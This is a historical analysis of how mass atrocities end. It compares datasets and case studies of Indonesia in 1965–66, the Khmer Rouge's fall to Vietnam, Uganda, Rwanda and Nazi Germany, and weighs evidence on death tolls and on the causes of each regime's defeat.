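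*How Mass Atrocities End* (de Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) argues that most perpetrators are able to stop because they kill for some further purpose, and that the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide have misled people about how killing ends. The regimes responsible for those two genocides treated extermination as at least as important as their own survival, and both diverted resources to it from a war they were losing. Only an army could stop them. Elsewhere, leaders killed to win or keep power, and could stop the killing themselves. Guatemala's army killed 100,000 to 150,000 Maya between 1981 and 1983, during a campaign against guerrillas, then turned to controlling the survivors once it had, in one officer's phrase, "killed them enough". Nigeria's army stopped when it defeated the breakaway region of Biafra in 1970, although some generals had made openly genocidal threats.

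Even Rwanda fits the contrast imperfectly. The rebels' victory ended the genocide, but as de Waal and colleagues point out, most of the massacres took place in the first three weeks, long before that victory.

The strength of a country's civil society may also help explain how long mass killings last. In *A Source of Escalation or a Source of Restraint?*, a study for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Chenoweth and Perkoski (2020) compared state-led mass killings in countries with strong and weak civil societies, meaning churches, unions, civic groups and other independent associations. Killings tended to be shorter where these associations were active, but also more lethal, especially where inequality was high. Chenoweth and Perkoski cannot tell whether the killings were more lethal because organised opponents are easier to find or because some associations join in. If opponents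 were easier to find, some of these killings may have been short because the government reached its targets quickly, although the associations may also have sheltered victims and pressed officials to stop.

### Killers who stop without winning

Where perpetrators gave up before reaching their aims, they were often divided. Sudan's government launched a campaign in the Nuba Mountains in 1992. De Waal and colleagues describe a split between party militants, who wanted to transform Nuba society completely, and army officers, who only wanted to contain a rebellion. The rebels held out against heavy odds, the army was exhausted, and people in the north were increasingly unhappy about the campaign's excesses. The officers prevailed, and a lower-level war replaced the campaign. This is close to what internal moderation means here, but the same government began another mass killing in Darfur about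 a decade later.

Endings of this kind have become more common since the mid-1980s, while planned endings have become rarer and the share of defeats has barely changed. The World Peace Foundation's explanation, in a summary of its 2016 book of case studies, is that during the Cold War a state could use overwhelming force against civilians and keep its international position. Afterwards, foreign mediators, peacekeepers, human rights norms and the spread of elections made that harder. Leaders adapted by working out how much violence the outside world would tolerate and how much they needed to stay in control, and on this account many moderated their methods without giving up any power.

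Conley and Hazlett also record whether a key leader lost power at the end of a mass killing while the regime stayed intact, through a coup, a natural death or a democratic change. This should help show how often killing depends on one person. At least three cases qualify: Burundi in 1972, the Soviet Union's treatment of German prisoners of war, and Algeria's civil war of the 1990s. The World Peace Foundation's website gives the last two this label. But a "key leader" need not be the ruler. In Burundi, the change that summer was a new government under a new prime minister, and President Micombero, who had presided over the slaughter, remained in office until 1976.

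### Indonesia, 1965–66

Indonesia is the clearest example of a short mass killing that achieved its aim and was followed by a lasting regime. In 1965 the country's communist party, the PKI, had an estimated 3 million members and 20 million affiliates. President Sukarno, who had tried to balance the communists against the army and the Muslim parties, was in declining health. When a coup attempt failed that October, army leaders under General Suharto blamed the PKI and set out to destroy it.

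According to the World Peace Foundation's *Indonesia* (2015), the killing in most areas began when anti-communist troops arrived from outside. The army often gave local vigilantes weapons and basic training. Together they raided houses and villages, usually working from blacklists, and often held people for weeks or months before killing them in secret. Few victims resisted, possibly because they hoped to show that the Communist Party had played no part in the coup.

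A wave of popular revenge could hardly end "as planned", so the classification depends on whether the army was in control. The historian Geoffrey Robinson argues in *Down to the Very Roots* that it was. The timing and scale of the killing varied with the politics and strength of the local army commanders, and everywhere the killing depended on the army's logistics.

Historians have never established how many people died in Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–1966. Thirty-nine studies and articles collected by 1990 gave figures from 78,000 to 2 million. Most scholars now accept 400,000 to 500,000, though Robert Cribb, a leading specialist, warns that the true figure could be half or twice that. The killing was largely over by March 1966, when Suharto formally dissolved the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI). He replaced Sukarno the following year, according to The Conversation's *How Indonesia's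 1965-1966 anti-communist purge remade a nation and the world*. He ruled until 1998.

Even if 500,000 people died and all belonged to the PKI, the army and its allies killed about one member in six. They stopped with most communists still alive because their aims, destroying the party as an organisation and putting the army in power, did not require killing everyone. Fear did much to secure those aims. The purge had forced everyone to declare for or against the PKI and had shown that the army would kill on a vast scale and could do so again. The state barred former members from many jobs, and open party politics did not return for more than thirty years. *1965 Today* notes that, half a century after the killing, nobody responsible had faced prosecution.

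Suharto stayed in power for 32 years after a six-month mass killing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that murderous regimes soon destroy themselves. This does not prove that the killing kept him in power, since Indonesia also became a pro-Western state during the Cold War and had other advantages. Burundi's army succeeded just as completely in its 1972 mass killing, but other officers removed President Micombero four years later.

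The regime's success did not end its killing for good either. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and the deaths there form a separate episode in Conley and Hazlett's data. East Timor was able to break away from Indonesia only after Suharto left office. His successor, B. J. Habibie, tried to liberalise the state, and Timorese leaders seized the opportunity, backed by the threat of foreign force. The change of president created no such opportunity in Papua, which also had a separatist movement, because the government and army had decided not to give up any more territory.

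### How firm the categories are

Researchers have to know what the killers wanted before they can say that a mass killing ended as planned. Often the best evidence of the killers' aim is the point at which they stopped, so the reasoning is partly circular. A government that gives up can also claim that whatever it achieved was its original aim.

Conley and Hazlett mark nine of the 43 cases as ones that another analyst might reasonably classify differently. At least three of the nine are among the sixteen they class as planned endings: Darfur and China's Cultural Revolution, which the World Peace Foundation lists among the cases with a second code, and the Soviet treatment of German prisoners. Reclassifying those three would lower the share of planned endings from 37 to 30 per cent. If all nine are currently classed as planned, reclassifying them all would lower it to 16 per cent. If only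 those three are, keeping them and reclassifying the other six as planned would raise it to 51 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to say that many killings ended in success, but the exact share is uncertain.

Other datasets disagree even about when a killing began and ended. Butcher and colleagues describe how each of their 201 episodes ended but do not sort the endings into types, so the 37 per cent cannot be checked directly against their data. Their episodes total about 524 years, an average of 2.6 years each, less than half the average in Conley and Hazlett's data. Butcher and colleagues use a lower death threshold, which lengthens any one killing but also brings in many small ones that never escalated. Only 85 of the 201 reach the level they suggest for genocide or politicide. An episode also ends after one calendar year with fewer than 25 deaths, so a killing that pauses that long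 and then resumes counts as two.

Datasets can differ widely on how long a mass killing lasted. The Political Instability Task Force's dataset, which is older and built on Harff's definition, treats the whole of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as one genocide. Butcher and colleagues found evidence of only two targeted massacres in that war, both in 1965. The Task Force also dates a genocide in Burundi to 1965–1973, but Butcher and colleagues found no targeted mass killing there between 1966 and 1971, and Conley and Hazlett date the slaughter to 1972 alone.

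### Killings outside the data

Because Conley and Hazlett start in 1945, they leave out Nazi Germany and the deadliest years of Stalin's rule. The World Peace Foundation's *List of Cases* includes the Soviet Union only for its treatment of German prisoners. It also omits the Great Leap famine, although its entry for Ethiopia covers famine as well as the Red Terror.

Adding these cases would probably change the proportions little. Germany would be another defeat, while de Waal and colleagues observe that Stalin could start and stop his terror by decree. Going further back would add more successes, since colonial and settler genocides mostly ended when the colonists had what they wanted. Counting deaths instead of episodes would make a much bigger difference. In a count of episodes, a famine that killed at least 25 million people would be one case in 44, with the same weight as a massacre of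 50,000.

Syria is also missing from Conley and Hazlett's list, presumably because the war was still going on when they compiled it. Bashar al-Assad's government began shooting protesters in March 2011, and a civil war followed. In 2022 the UN human rights office estimated that all sides together had killed about 307,000 civilians in the war's first ten years. In late November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive. They took Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia, ending more than half a century of rule by his family.

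Rebels overthrew Assad in Syria after nearly fourteen years of killing, but under the 5,000-death rule the episode would probably have ended several years earlier. By 2020 Assad had recovered most of the large cities with Russian and Iranian help, a ceasefire had frozen the front in the north-west, and civilian deaths had fallen steeply. An analyst who applied the rule strictly might therefore conclude that the killing ended because Assad had largely won, not because rebels defeated him. New evidence could still change the end date, because tens of thousands of Syrians disappeared in his prisons and nobody yet knows when most of them died.

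## The Khmer Rouge: defeat by Vietnam after less than four years

In Cambodia, the regime and its killing ended together in early January 1979, when a Vietnamese army drove Pol Pot out of Phnom Penh. The way the war came about only partly supports the view that this defeat was the natural end of a regime too extreme to coexist with any neighbor. The Khmer Rouge did attack Vietnam first, and repeatedly, which fits that view.

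### From the emptied cities to the purge of the East

The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975, about two weeks before the Vietnamese communists took Saigon. In *The Third Indochina War*, Ang thinks the Khmer Rouge hurried to show that they could win without Vietnamese help. Within days their soldiers had marched the capital's some two million people, including refugees from the civil war, into the countryside. They emptied the other towns too. The party abolished money and markets, put almost everyone to work in farming collectives, and took much of the rice.

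Hunger followed quickly. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, cites two of the regime's own population figures, 7.74 million for March 1976 and a confidential 7.33 million for that August. If these are roughly right, the country lost about 400,000 people in five months. Townspeople fared worst. The party classed them as "new citizens", its label for anyone who had come under its control only with the victory. Tufts University quotes Kiernan's estimate that about 25 per cent of the urban population died, compared with 15 per cent of the rural population. Heuveline calculates that life expectancy at birth fell from about fifty years in the late 1960s to 16.7 years for females and 8.1 for males under the regime.

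Khmer Rouge leaders blamed enemies for the regime's failures. *Vietnam's Military and Political Challenges in Cambodia* (Path and Nhem, 2022) draws on the memoirs of a Vietnamese general who, years later, encountered former Khmer Rouge cadres in a class for officials of the government that replaced the regime. They still insisted that Pol Pot's policy had been correct and that local people had misapplied or sabotaged it. Anyone who believed this had a reason to look for more saboteurs each time the harvest fell short.

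The first suspects were communists with ties to Vietnam. Up to 2,000 Cambodian communists had taken refuge in North Vietnam in the mid-1950s, and Pol Pot distrusted them when they came home to fight. He began removing them from their posts in 1972, and the party executed most of them. After 1975 the purges spread to the army and the party leadership. In September 1977 Pol Pot told China's leader, Hua Guofeng, that Vietnam and its allies had placed five agents at the centre of his party and between four and ten in each division, and that he had basically dealt with the problem by June. His foreign minister, Ieng Sary, admitted long afterwards that the regime had invented the conspiracies to justify the purges.

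Pol Pot then purged the Eastern Zone, which lay along the Vietnamese border. The Khmer Rouge governed through regional zones, each with its own troops, and the Eastern Zone's commander, So Phim, had worked closely with the Vietnamese. When Vietnam successfully hit back at Cambodian raids in 1977, Pol Pot took the defeats as evidence of treason. Party leaders spoke of easterners as having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". They summoned officers to "study meetings", where soldiers disarmed and shot them. So Phim died in the purge. According to Path and Nhem, he could not believe that Pol Pot would turn on him and blamed the confusion on a conspiracy against Pol Pot.

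By May 1978 the surviving eastern cadres had rebelled. *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia* describes them as a largely loyal opposition until the purge drove them to rebel. In *Rebel Revolutionaries*, Kiernan recounts that troops from the centre and two other zones killed most of the Eastern Zone's party leaders within a week, then attacked its 1.7 million civilians. By December they had massacred more than 100,000 people, and possibly as many as 250,000.

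### How many died, and how many of them at the end

Kiernan calls the eastern massacres the most horrific slaughter of the whole period, and the figures support this for the East. About 21 per cent of Cambodia's population died in the regime's 45 months, an average of 2.8 per cent every six months. The eastern massacres killed between 6 and 15 per cent of the zone's people in about six months, not counting those who starved.

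It is less clear whether the death rate rose across the country as a whole. The massacres in the East account for between 5 and 13 per cent of Heuveline's national total of 1.9 million deaths, and took place over six months, which is 13 per cent of the regime's time in power. So the massacres alone do not show that Cambodians were dying faster in 1978 than in 1976, when hunger probably killed more people than violence did. USF Libraries' *Massacres in the Eastern Zone of Cambodia* does call 1978 the worst year for killings. Either way, the killing was not tapering off when Vietnam invaded.

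The national death toll rests on three kinds of evidence. Kiernan's best-known figure, 1.671 million, comes from about 500 family interviews, most of them with refugees on the Thai border and the rest in France. He worked out a death rate for each ethnic and regional community and applied it to that community's size. However, people who managed to flee may not be typical, and the interviews leave out families with no survivors. As a check, Kiernan projected the 1975 population forward at 1 per cent a year, which gave 8.21 million for January 1979. Demographers put the actual population at about 6.36 million, a shortfall of 1.85 million.

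Heuveline's simulation doesn't use interviews, and its median is only slightly higher than Kiernan's figures. But its ranges are wide, with a 95 per cent interval for violent deaths of 728,000 to 1.46 million.

The third method is to count graves. By 1999 the Documentation Center of Cambodia, a research institute in Phnom Penh, had mapped about 20,000 burial pits, which it estimated held 1.1 million victims of execution. That is almost exactly Heuveline's median for violent deaths, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Kiernan objects that nobody had exhumed all the pits, counted the bodies or established how each person died, and that some graves held people who had starved. The centre's researcher, Craig Etcheson, assumed that executions made up 30 to 50 per cent of all deaths, and from this calculated a total of as much as three million. Heuveline's model puts the probability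 of a total above three million at about 0.5 per cent.

An older estimate by the historian Milton Osborne attributes 31 per cent of deaths to executions, which would be about 520,000 of the 1.671 million deaths Kiernan estimates. The number executed could therefore be half a million or well over a million. The total death toll is also uncertain, and Heuveline's interval runs from 700,000 below his median to more than 800,000 above it.

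### Why a weak state attacked a much stronger one

According to Path and Nhem, armed clashes along the border rose from 174 in 1975 to 254 in 1976 and 1,150 in 1977, and Cambodian forces started most of them. On 30 April 1977, the second anniversary of the fall of Saigon, Pol Pot launched a large, planned attack into southern Vietnam. In September his troops struck the Vietnamese province of Tây Ninh. Cambodia had perhaps 180,000 soldiers. Vietnam had several times Cambodia's population and an army that had just defeated a state armed by the United States.

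The Khmer Rouge acted partly out of fear of Vietnam, and the fear had some basis. Some Vietnamese leaders had long wanted a single communist movement for Indochina under their leadership, and in July 1977 Vietnam signed a treaty that tied Laos closely to it. Most specialists believe Hanoi had given up its plan for an "Indochina Federation" in the 1930s, but the Khmer Rouge believed Hanoi was still pursuing it. Their *Black Book*, published in September 1978, described the plan as a scheme to swallow Cambodia.

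The Mekong Delta, in southern Vietnam, had once been Khmer territory and still had a large Khmer population. *Vietnam–Cambodia–China Relations, 1950s–1975* reports the argument that the attacks continued earlier ethnic conflict there and that the Khmer Rouge wanted the delta back.

China's support made the gamble look safer. Mao had praised Pol Pot lavishly in 1975, and Hua gave him a triumphant welcome in September 1977, during the border fighting. China trained and armed his forces, and its engineers were building an airfield from which warplanes could have reached Ho Chi Minh City in half an hour. Beijing wanted a counterweight to Vietnam, which it saw as a Soviet ally, but it never promised to fight for Cambodia. In August 1978 the Chinese advised Pol Pot to prepare for a protracted war, which suggested that they did not plan to send troops.

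This explains why the Khmer Rouge distrusted Vietnam, but it does not fully explain why they attacked. Cambodia was the weaker state and could have tried to buy time. Vietnam gave it chances to do so. It returned the disputed island of Poulo Wai in August 1975, proposed a summit in February 1977, which Pol Pot declined, and asked China more than once to mediate. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* attributes such behaviour to ideology, because leaders who are sure that history is on their side will take risks that leaders interested only in keeping power would avoid. Pol Pot fits this well. He had also just won a civil war that his Vietnamese allies had urged him to pause.

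The purge and the border war then made each other worse. Pol Pot stepped up arrests in the East at the same time as the April 1977 offensive because he did not want suspects near the front. The arrests drove officers to flee to Vietnam, and he could take their flight as proof that they had been Vietnamese agents.

### How Vietnam decided to invade

By early 1977 about 100,000 Cambodians had crossed the border into Vietnam. Vietnam still had diplomatic relations with the Khmer Rouge and hoped to calm them, so at first it persuaded some refugees to return and handed over defectors. Khmer Rouge soldiers executed them as soon as they arrived.

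That policy was changing by the time Hun Sen, a 25-year-old regimental commander in the Eastern Zone, crossed a minefield into Vietnam with four comrades on the night of 20 June 1977. His superior had just made him summon his own officers to a "study meeting". The Vietnamese suspected him of spying and interrogated him for days. They came to value what he knew about the Khmer Rouge army, and on 12 May 1978 he became commander of Unit 125, the first unit of a new Cambodian force. (Much of this account comes from Hun Sen and his veterans, who had good reason to improve it.)

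Historians disagree about when Vietnam decided to invade. In September 1977 its leaders were still weighing whether to help friendly Cambodians take over from within or to press Pol Pot into negotiating. On 25 December they sent troops into eastern Cambodia as a warning. The troops stopped 24 miles short of Phnom Penh and withdrew, and Pol Pot broke off relations. Path and Nhem date the decision to overthrow him to January 1978. Ang places the decision to invade after June, when the mutiny in eastern Cambodia had failed. Both could be right if Hanoi decided in January to overthrow Pol Pot but hoped until June that Cambodians would do most of the fighting.

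While it waited, Vietnam suffered 30,642 casualties between December 1977 and mid-June 1978, including 6,902 soldiers killed, and moved nearly 300,000 people away from the border. China cut off all aid in the spring, and in October the United States chose to improve relations with Beijing before relations with Hanoi. On 3 November Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, which gave it some protection against Chinese retaliation.

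On 23 December 1978 Prime Minister Pham Van Dong told the National Assembly that Vietnam had to defeat the Khmer Rouge to defend its own sovereignty and to back a new Cambodian leadership that would keep Chinese influence out. The suffering of Cambodians played little part in Hanoi's stated reasoning. Vietnam chose to take the whole country rather than only destroy the Khmer Rouge forces on the border, partly because it expected the world to forget the matter within two weeks. Vietnamese officials later admitted that the decision was a strategic mistake.

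### Why the army collapsed in two weeks

Vietnam's generals planned to attack on 4 January 1979, when the ground would be dry and the rice ready for harvest. The Khmer Rouge learned of the plan and struck first, on 23 December, so Vietnam brought the invasion forward to Christmas Day. Its plan called for 18 divisions, 600 armoured vehicles, 137 aircraft and as many as 250,000 men. Other figures for the invading force are much lower, from 100,000 in Time's *Cambodia* to 120,000 in Country Studies' *The Fall of Democratic Kampuchea*. Phnom Penh fell on 7 January, almost without a shot.

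Pol Pot had massed his best troops near the border, where tanks and aircraft could break through and face little resistance beyond. He had also spent a year killing the officers who knew that border best, and those who escaped told the Vietnamese where his units were. It is hard to say how much this purge mattered, because the invaders were so much stronger that even without it the Eastern Zone's forces would probably have delayed them only for weeks.

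The Khmer Rouge survived the invasion as an organisation. Their units fought hard as they withdrew and inflicted heavy losses on the Vietnamese armour. According to EBSCO's *Vietnamese Troops Withdraw from Cambodia*, the leadership and command structure came through largely intact and re-formed along the Thai border. But in two weeks the Khmer Rouge lost control of the country's roads, towns and people, and with it the ability to kill on a national scale.

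The new government took office on 10 January. Its head of state, Heng Samrin, had commanded an eastern division and helped lead the mutiny. Hun Sen's Unit 125 had grown to 21 battalions, which became the core of a new army. Hun Sen was prime minister by 1985 and held the post until 2023, when he passed it to his son. Pol Pot's purge had driven out some of the men who replaced him, and their regime lasted far longer than his, but they could not have taken power without the Vietnamese army.

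### Would the regime have fallen without the war?

A coup looks unlikely. Hun Sen considered starting a revolt in 1977 with the 2,000 men under his command, but concluded that Pol Pot's forces would crush it within a month. The Eastern Zone revolted on a much larger scale a year later and lost its leaders in a week. Levitsky and Way argue that Pol Pot could purge so many senior figures without splitting the leadership only because it was unusually cohesive. Their claim seems too strong for Cambodia, where a whole zone took up arms. But the rebels were regional commanders under attack, and nobody in the inner circle is known to have moved against Pol Pot.

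There is little sign of moderation either. In December 1978 the regime let in two American journalists and a sympathetic British academic, who was murdered by a gunman in Phnom Penh two days before the invasion. The invitation was a diplomatic move to win support against Vietnam, and the killing in the East went on until the invasion.

Economic collapse is the hardest of the three to judge, because by any normal standard it had already happened. Even soldiers went hungry. Hun Sen and his men had not eaten rice for several months when they reached Vietnam. Yet famine seldom brings down a regime of this type, and the Chinese communists survived a much larger one. The limit was the shrinking population. By Heuveline's estimates it fell from about 8.1 million to 6.4 million in under four years, a pace that would halve it about every eleven years. Some of that fall was flight and expulsion, so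 deaths alone would have taken somewhat longer to halve it. The regime could not have kept this up for decades, because it would have run out of farmers and soldiers, but it might well have eased the killing and stayed in power, as other communist regimes did.

That is a guess, because Vietnam overthrew the regime before it could be tested. We can say with more confidence that, at the regime's average pace, about half a million more people would have died in each further year.

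### An early death, but was it inevitable?

Levitsky and Way class the Khmer Rouge as an example of a "radical path to early death", along with the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 and the first Taliban regime in Afghanistan. In each case, the regime's radical behaviour provoked a foreign army into destroying it before it could consolidate. They argue that regimes that survive their early wars emerge with a united elite, a loyal army and no organised rivals.

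The theory therefore explains why such a regime would find itself at war, but it does much less to explain why this one lost. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions on their list led to a civil or foreign war, and most of the regimes survived. Stalin also purged his officers before a war, and the Soviet Union lost enormous territory in 1941 but recovered. Cambodia, by contrast, was small enough for a mechanised army to cross in a fortnight, and its neighbour was willing to invade. Such willingness is uncommon. The United States, for example, backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles but never sent its own army to invade.

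Vietnam might not have invaded in 1978 if Pol Pot had accepted the summit or China had put troops in Cambodia. A year earlier, Vietnamese forces had turned back on the road to Phnom Penh, when some of Vietnam's leaders still hoped that China would change its position. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for the invasion, but this came too late to save the regime, and China withdrew within a month.

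Foreign governments then helped the Khmer Rouge survive. China supplied them, and the United States and most Western governments backed them diplomatically against Vietnam, a Soviet ally. According to Tufts University, the Khmer Rouge held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations until 1993. They kept fighting from the Thai border until the late 1990s. Because the movement survived for nearly two decades after losing power, it was probably not close to collapse while it still ruled Cambodia. Its foreign support also shows that mass murder did not, by itself, turn other states against it.

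### Uganda in 1979 and Rwanda in 1994

Idi Amin fell three months after Pol Pot, in much the same way. In October 1978 Ugandan troops seized a strip of north-western Tanzania, by some accounts while chasing mutineers from Amin's own army, and Amin declared it annexed. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, drove them out and then invaded Uganda. His army and Ugandan exiles took Kampala in April 1979, despite troops that Libya had sent to save Amin. Amin had been killing Ugandans for nearly eight years when the war began. Nyerere despised him and had given refuge to the president Amin had overthrown, but he went to war because Amin had invaded his country.

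Rwanda's killers lost to a rebel army that had been at war with the government before the genocide. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, had invaded from Uganda in October 1990 to win the right to return and a share of power. A 1993 peace agreement paused the war, but when the genocide began in April 1994 the rebels resumed their advance. They took the capital, Kigali, in early July and drove the government out of the country later that month. By then stopping the slaughter was one of their declared aims, and many of the victims were their relatives, so their motive was more mixed than Vietnam's or Tanzania's. Foreign governments did far less, and the United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers in the first weeks.

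For most of Rwanda's Tutsi, the rebels came too late. *The Death Toll of the Rwandan Genocide* (2005) explains that the toll depends on how many Tutsi lived there before the genocide. If they were 8 per cent of the population, as the old government stated, about 500,000 died. If they were 12 per cent, as the historian Gérard Prunier thought more likely, about 800,000 died, or 84 per cent of them.

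The defeated Rwandan army escaped into Zaire with its weapons and many of its leaders, regrouped in the refugee camps and raided Rwanda from there until 1996, much as the Khmer Rouge did from the Thai border. Amin's army scattered, and Amin went into exile and died in Saudi Arabia in 2003.

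## Nazi Germany: a war of conquest lost after twelve years

Like the Khmer Rouge, the Nazi regime fell to countries it had attacked. But Pol Pot's army collapsed in two weeks, whereas Germany conquered most of Europe in the first three years of its war, and most of the people it killed lived in the countries it conquered. Adolf Hitler took power in January 1933, and until the war his regime killed thousands of people rather than millions. Mass killing began in the autumn of 1939, more than halfway through the regime's twelve years, and continued until Allied armies overran Germany in 1945.

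### How the killing followed the army

The regime began its systematic killing with patients in German hospitals and asylums. In October 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill those they judged incurable, and he backdated the order to 1 September, the day he invaded Poland. He had ruled out passing a law, and the historian Ian Kershaw writes in *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) that a few lines typed on Hitler's private headed paper were enough. Kershaw adds that the programme had killed more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people by mid-1941. Hitler stopped the gassing of patients that August, after protests led by the Catholic bishop of Münster. This was one of the few times that public opinion in Germany restrained the regime, but staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

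Fewer than 1 per cent of Germans were Jewish. Most of Europe's Jews lived in Poland and the western Soviet Union, and Germany gained power over them by invading Poland in 1939 and the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The Einsatzgruppen, four squads of police and men from the SS, the Nazi party's security force under Heinrich Himmler, followed the army into the Soviet Union. They numbered little more than 3,000, but they recruited tens of thousands of local militiamen, and battalions of armed police joined them from the autumn. According to the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, which reprints part of his book *The Wages of Destruction*, one of the squads had killed more than 270,000 people by the spring of 1942, nearly all of them Jews.

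Captured soldiers died in even greater numbers. The German army took 3.35 million Soviet prisoners in 1941, and Tooze calculates from its records that only 1.1 million were still alive at the end of December. The army and the SS had shot at least 600,000, and the others had died of hunger, cold and disease. The deaths in 1941 were about two-thirds of all deaths of Soviet prisoners in German hands during the war. Tooze writes that if the killing had stopped in early 1942, the mass death of these prisoners would have been the regime's greatest single crime.

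The SS moved from shooting to gas because shooting was slow and hard on the men who did it. It opened its first death camp, Chełmno in western Poland, in December 1941. Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka followed between March and July 1942, and Auschwitz later became the deadliest.

| Period | The war | The killing |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 – May 1941 | Germany conquers Poland, then France and much of the rest of Europe | Doctors gas patients; SS and police shoot tens of thousands of people in Poland |
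| June – December 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union and fails to take Moscow | Mass shootings of Soviet Jews; about 2.25 million Soviet prisoners die (Tooze) |
| 1942 | Last great German advance, to Stalingrad and the Caucasus | The death camps kill most of Poland's Jews |
| 1943 | Germany loses at Stalingrad and Kursk; Italy surrenders | The SS empties the remaining ghettos and closes Treblinka and Sobibór |
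| 1944 – May 1945 | Allied armies close in from east and west | The SS deports about 440,000 Jews from Hungary in eight weeks and kills most of them at Auschwitz; thousands of prisoners die on forced marches |

Conquest made the killing possible, but defeats at the front did not slow it. The SS deported Hungary's Jews in the early summer of 1944, after Germany had been retreating for more than a year. The killing in each area stopped when the SS had finished there or when an Allied army arrived.

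### The gamble on the Soviet Union and the United States

Hitler went to war in 1939 although his own commanders thought the odds very poor. In interviews with the historian Laurence Rees, Tooze explains that Hitler had concluded the odds would only get worse. He believed that a Jewish conspiracy now directed the United States, and that American industry would sooner or later back Britain and France. German rearmament had also reached the limits of the economy. The air force alone was planning a fleet that would have cost about a third of national income each year, and early in 1939 the government had to cut arms production just as Britain was speeding up.

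The defeat of France in June 1940 made the next gamble, invading the Soviet Union, look reasonable. Britain would not make peace, and its navy cut Germany off from overseas food and oil. Christian Gerlach, a historian of German occupation policy, told the World Socialist Web Site (2023) that Nazi leaders feared a repeat of the First World War, when shortages had led to defeat and revolution. Tooze writes that by December 1940 the whole leadership believed this was the last year they could be confident about food. They looked to Ukraine for grain, but its harvest fed the Soviet cities that Stalin's industrialisation had created, leaving little for export. Germany could have the grain only if those cities went without.

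The planners reasoned about fuel in the same way. Germany needed many more aircraft to match the British and Americans, and it made the petrol for them from coal. Tooze told Rees that by the spring of 1941 it was obvious there would never be enough coal. The planners therefore assumed that the army would reach the Caucasus by the end of the year and that Baku's oilfields would be supplying Germany in 1942.

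Baku was more than 2,000 kilometres from the German front line. The German army planned to destroy the Red Army within the first 500, because beyond that distance German fuel lorries burned as much petrol as they delivered (Robert Gordon, *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, 2008, a review of Tooze's book). So the economic plan needed an advance several times deeper than the army was preparing for, and the army's plan could work only if the Soviet state collapsed at once, which it did not. By August 1941 heavy fighting around Smolensk had halted the central advance, and Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, admitted that the Germans had underestimated the "Russian colossus". In December the Red Army drove them back from Moscow.

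On 11 December, with that defeat under way, Hitler declared war on the United States, four days after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor. The Hudson Institute's *'Hitler's American Gamble' Review* ranks this as his worst blunder. Klaus Schmider, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, sees it as an opportunistic gamble, and it had some logic. The United States was already arming Britain, and its first appropriation for this, in March 1941, was worth two years of German arms production, according to Gordon. If war with the United States was coming anyway, a German leader could argue that it was better to have it early, because American rearmament had barely begun and Japan would now tie down part of the American forces.

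The figures collected by the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, show what Germany had taken on:

| Country | National output in 1942 (billion dollars, 1990 prices) | Tanks and self-propelled guns built, 1942–44 | Combat aircraft built, 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,235 | 86,000 | 153,100 |
| Britain | 353 | 20,700 | 61,600 |
| Soviet Union | 274 | 77,500 | 84,800 |
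| Germany with Austria | 444 | 35,200 | 65,000 |

The Allies built about five tanks and between four and five aircraft for every German one. Most of the economic gap came from the United States. Britain and the Soviet Union had a combined output of 627 billion dollars in 1942, against 705 billion for Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France. Germany could extract only 30 to 40 per cent of French output, so the two sides were about level. With the United States included, the ratio was more than two and a half to one in the Allies' favour, although some American output went to the war against Japan.

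After losing its western territories, the Soviet Union had an economy less than two-thirds the size of Germany's, but it still built more than twice as many tanks. It had help, including some 400,000 American trucks, but Harrison also credits coercion, national feeling and a system of food collection that kept farmers from starving the towns.

The regime's killing made its shortages worse. Gordon cites Tooze's estimate that seven million prisoners of war and forced labourers died of the conditions in which the Germans held them, while German industry was desperately short of workers. Conquest also yielded much less than the planners had expected. France, which Germany had not invaded for its resources, supplied as much food as all the occupied Soviet lands.

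### Was the regime bound to destroy itself?

The historian Hans Mommsen argued that the Nazi state had no settled way of making policy, so rival offices competed by proposing ever harsher measures, and each measure made the next one easier. Kershaw's *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"* (1995) explains that Mommsen's term covers both the regime's destructiveness and its self-destruction. In this account, the regime's leaders became unable to contemplate retreat or a compromise peace, and the political system eventually collapsed. Hitler also matters less than one might expect. The Independent's obituary, *Hans Mommsen*, summarises his view that the murder of the Jews grew out of this process and that Hitler had no long-term plan for it.

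Kershaw gives Hitler a larger role, though mostly as a figure in whose name others acted. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, in which followers obey a leader because they believe in his heroic mission, whatever office he holds. Hitler was a lazy administrator. He usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents and had let cabinet meetings lapse by early 1938. Officials who wanted to get ahead had to guess what he would like, which one of them called "working towards the Führer", and radical proposals were the safest guess.

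Arthur Greiser, who governed a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, shows how this worked. He had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews in his territory when, in May 1942, he proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials worried that word would get out, as it had about the killing of German patients, and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser replied that this was unnecessary because Hitler had told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

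Kershaw concludes that a regime like Hitler's could never settle down, because a charismatic leader has to keep producing successes. Hitler's mission was racial empire, which meant war. Kershaw rejects the objection that the regime might have lasted if it had not lost the war, because war was its purpose. He writes that the gamble had failed by the end of 1941, although the fighting went on for more than three years.

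The argument contains two claims: that Hitler's regime would go to war sooner or later, and that it would lose. The first seems very well supported. Tooze reaches the same conclusion from the economic side, and says that Hitler was even a little disappointed to get his way over Czechoslovakia in 1938 without fighting. The second is harder to derive from conditions inside Germany, because it depended on what Germany's enemies did.

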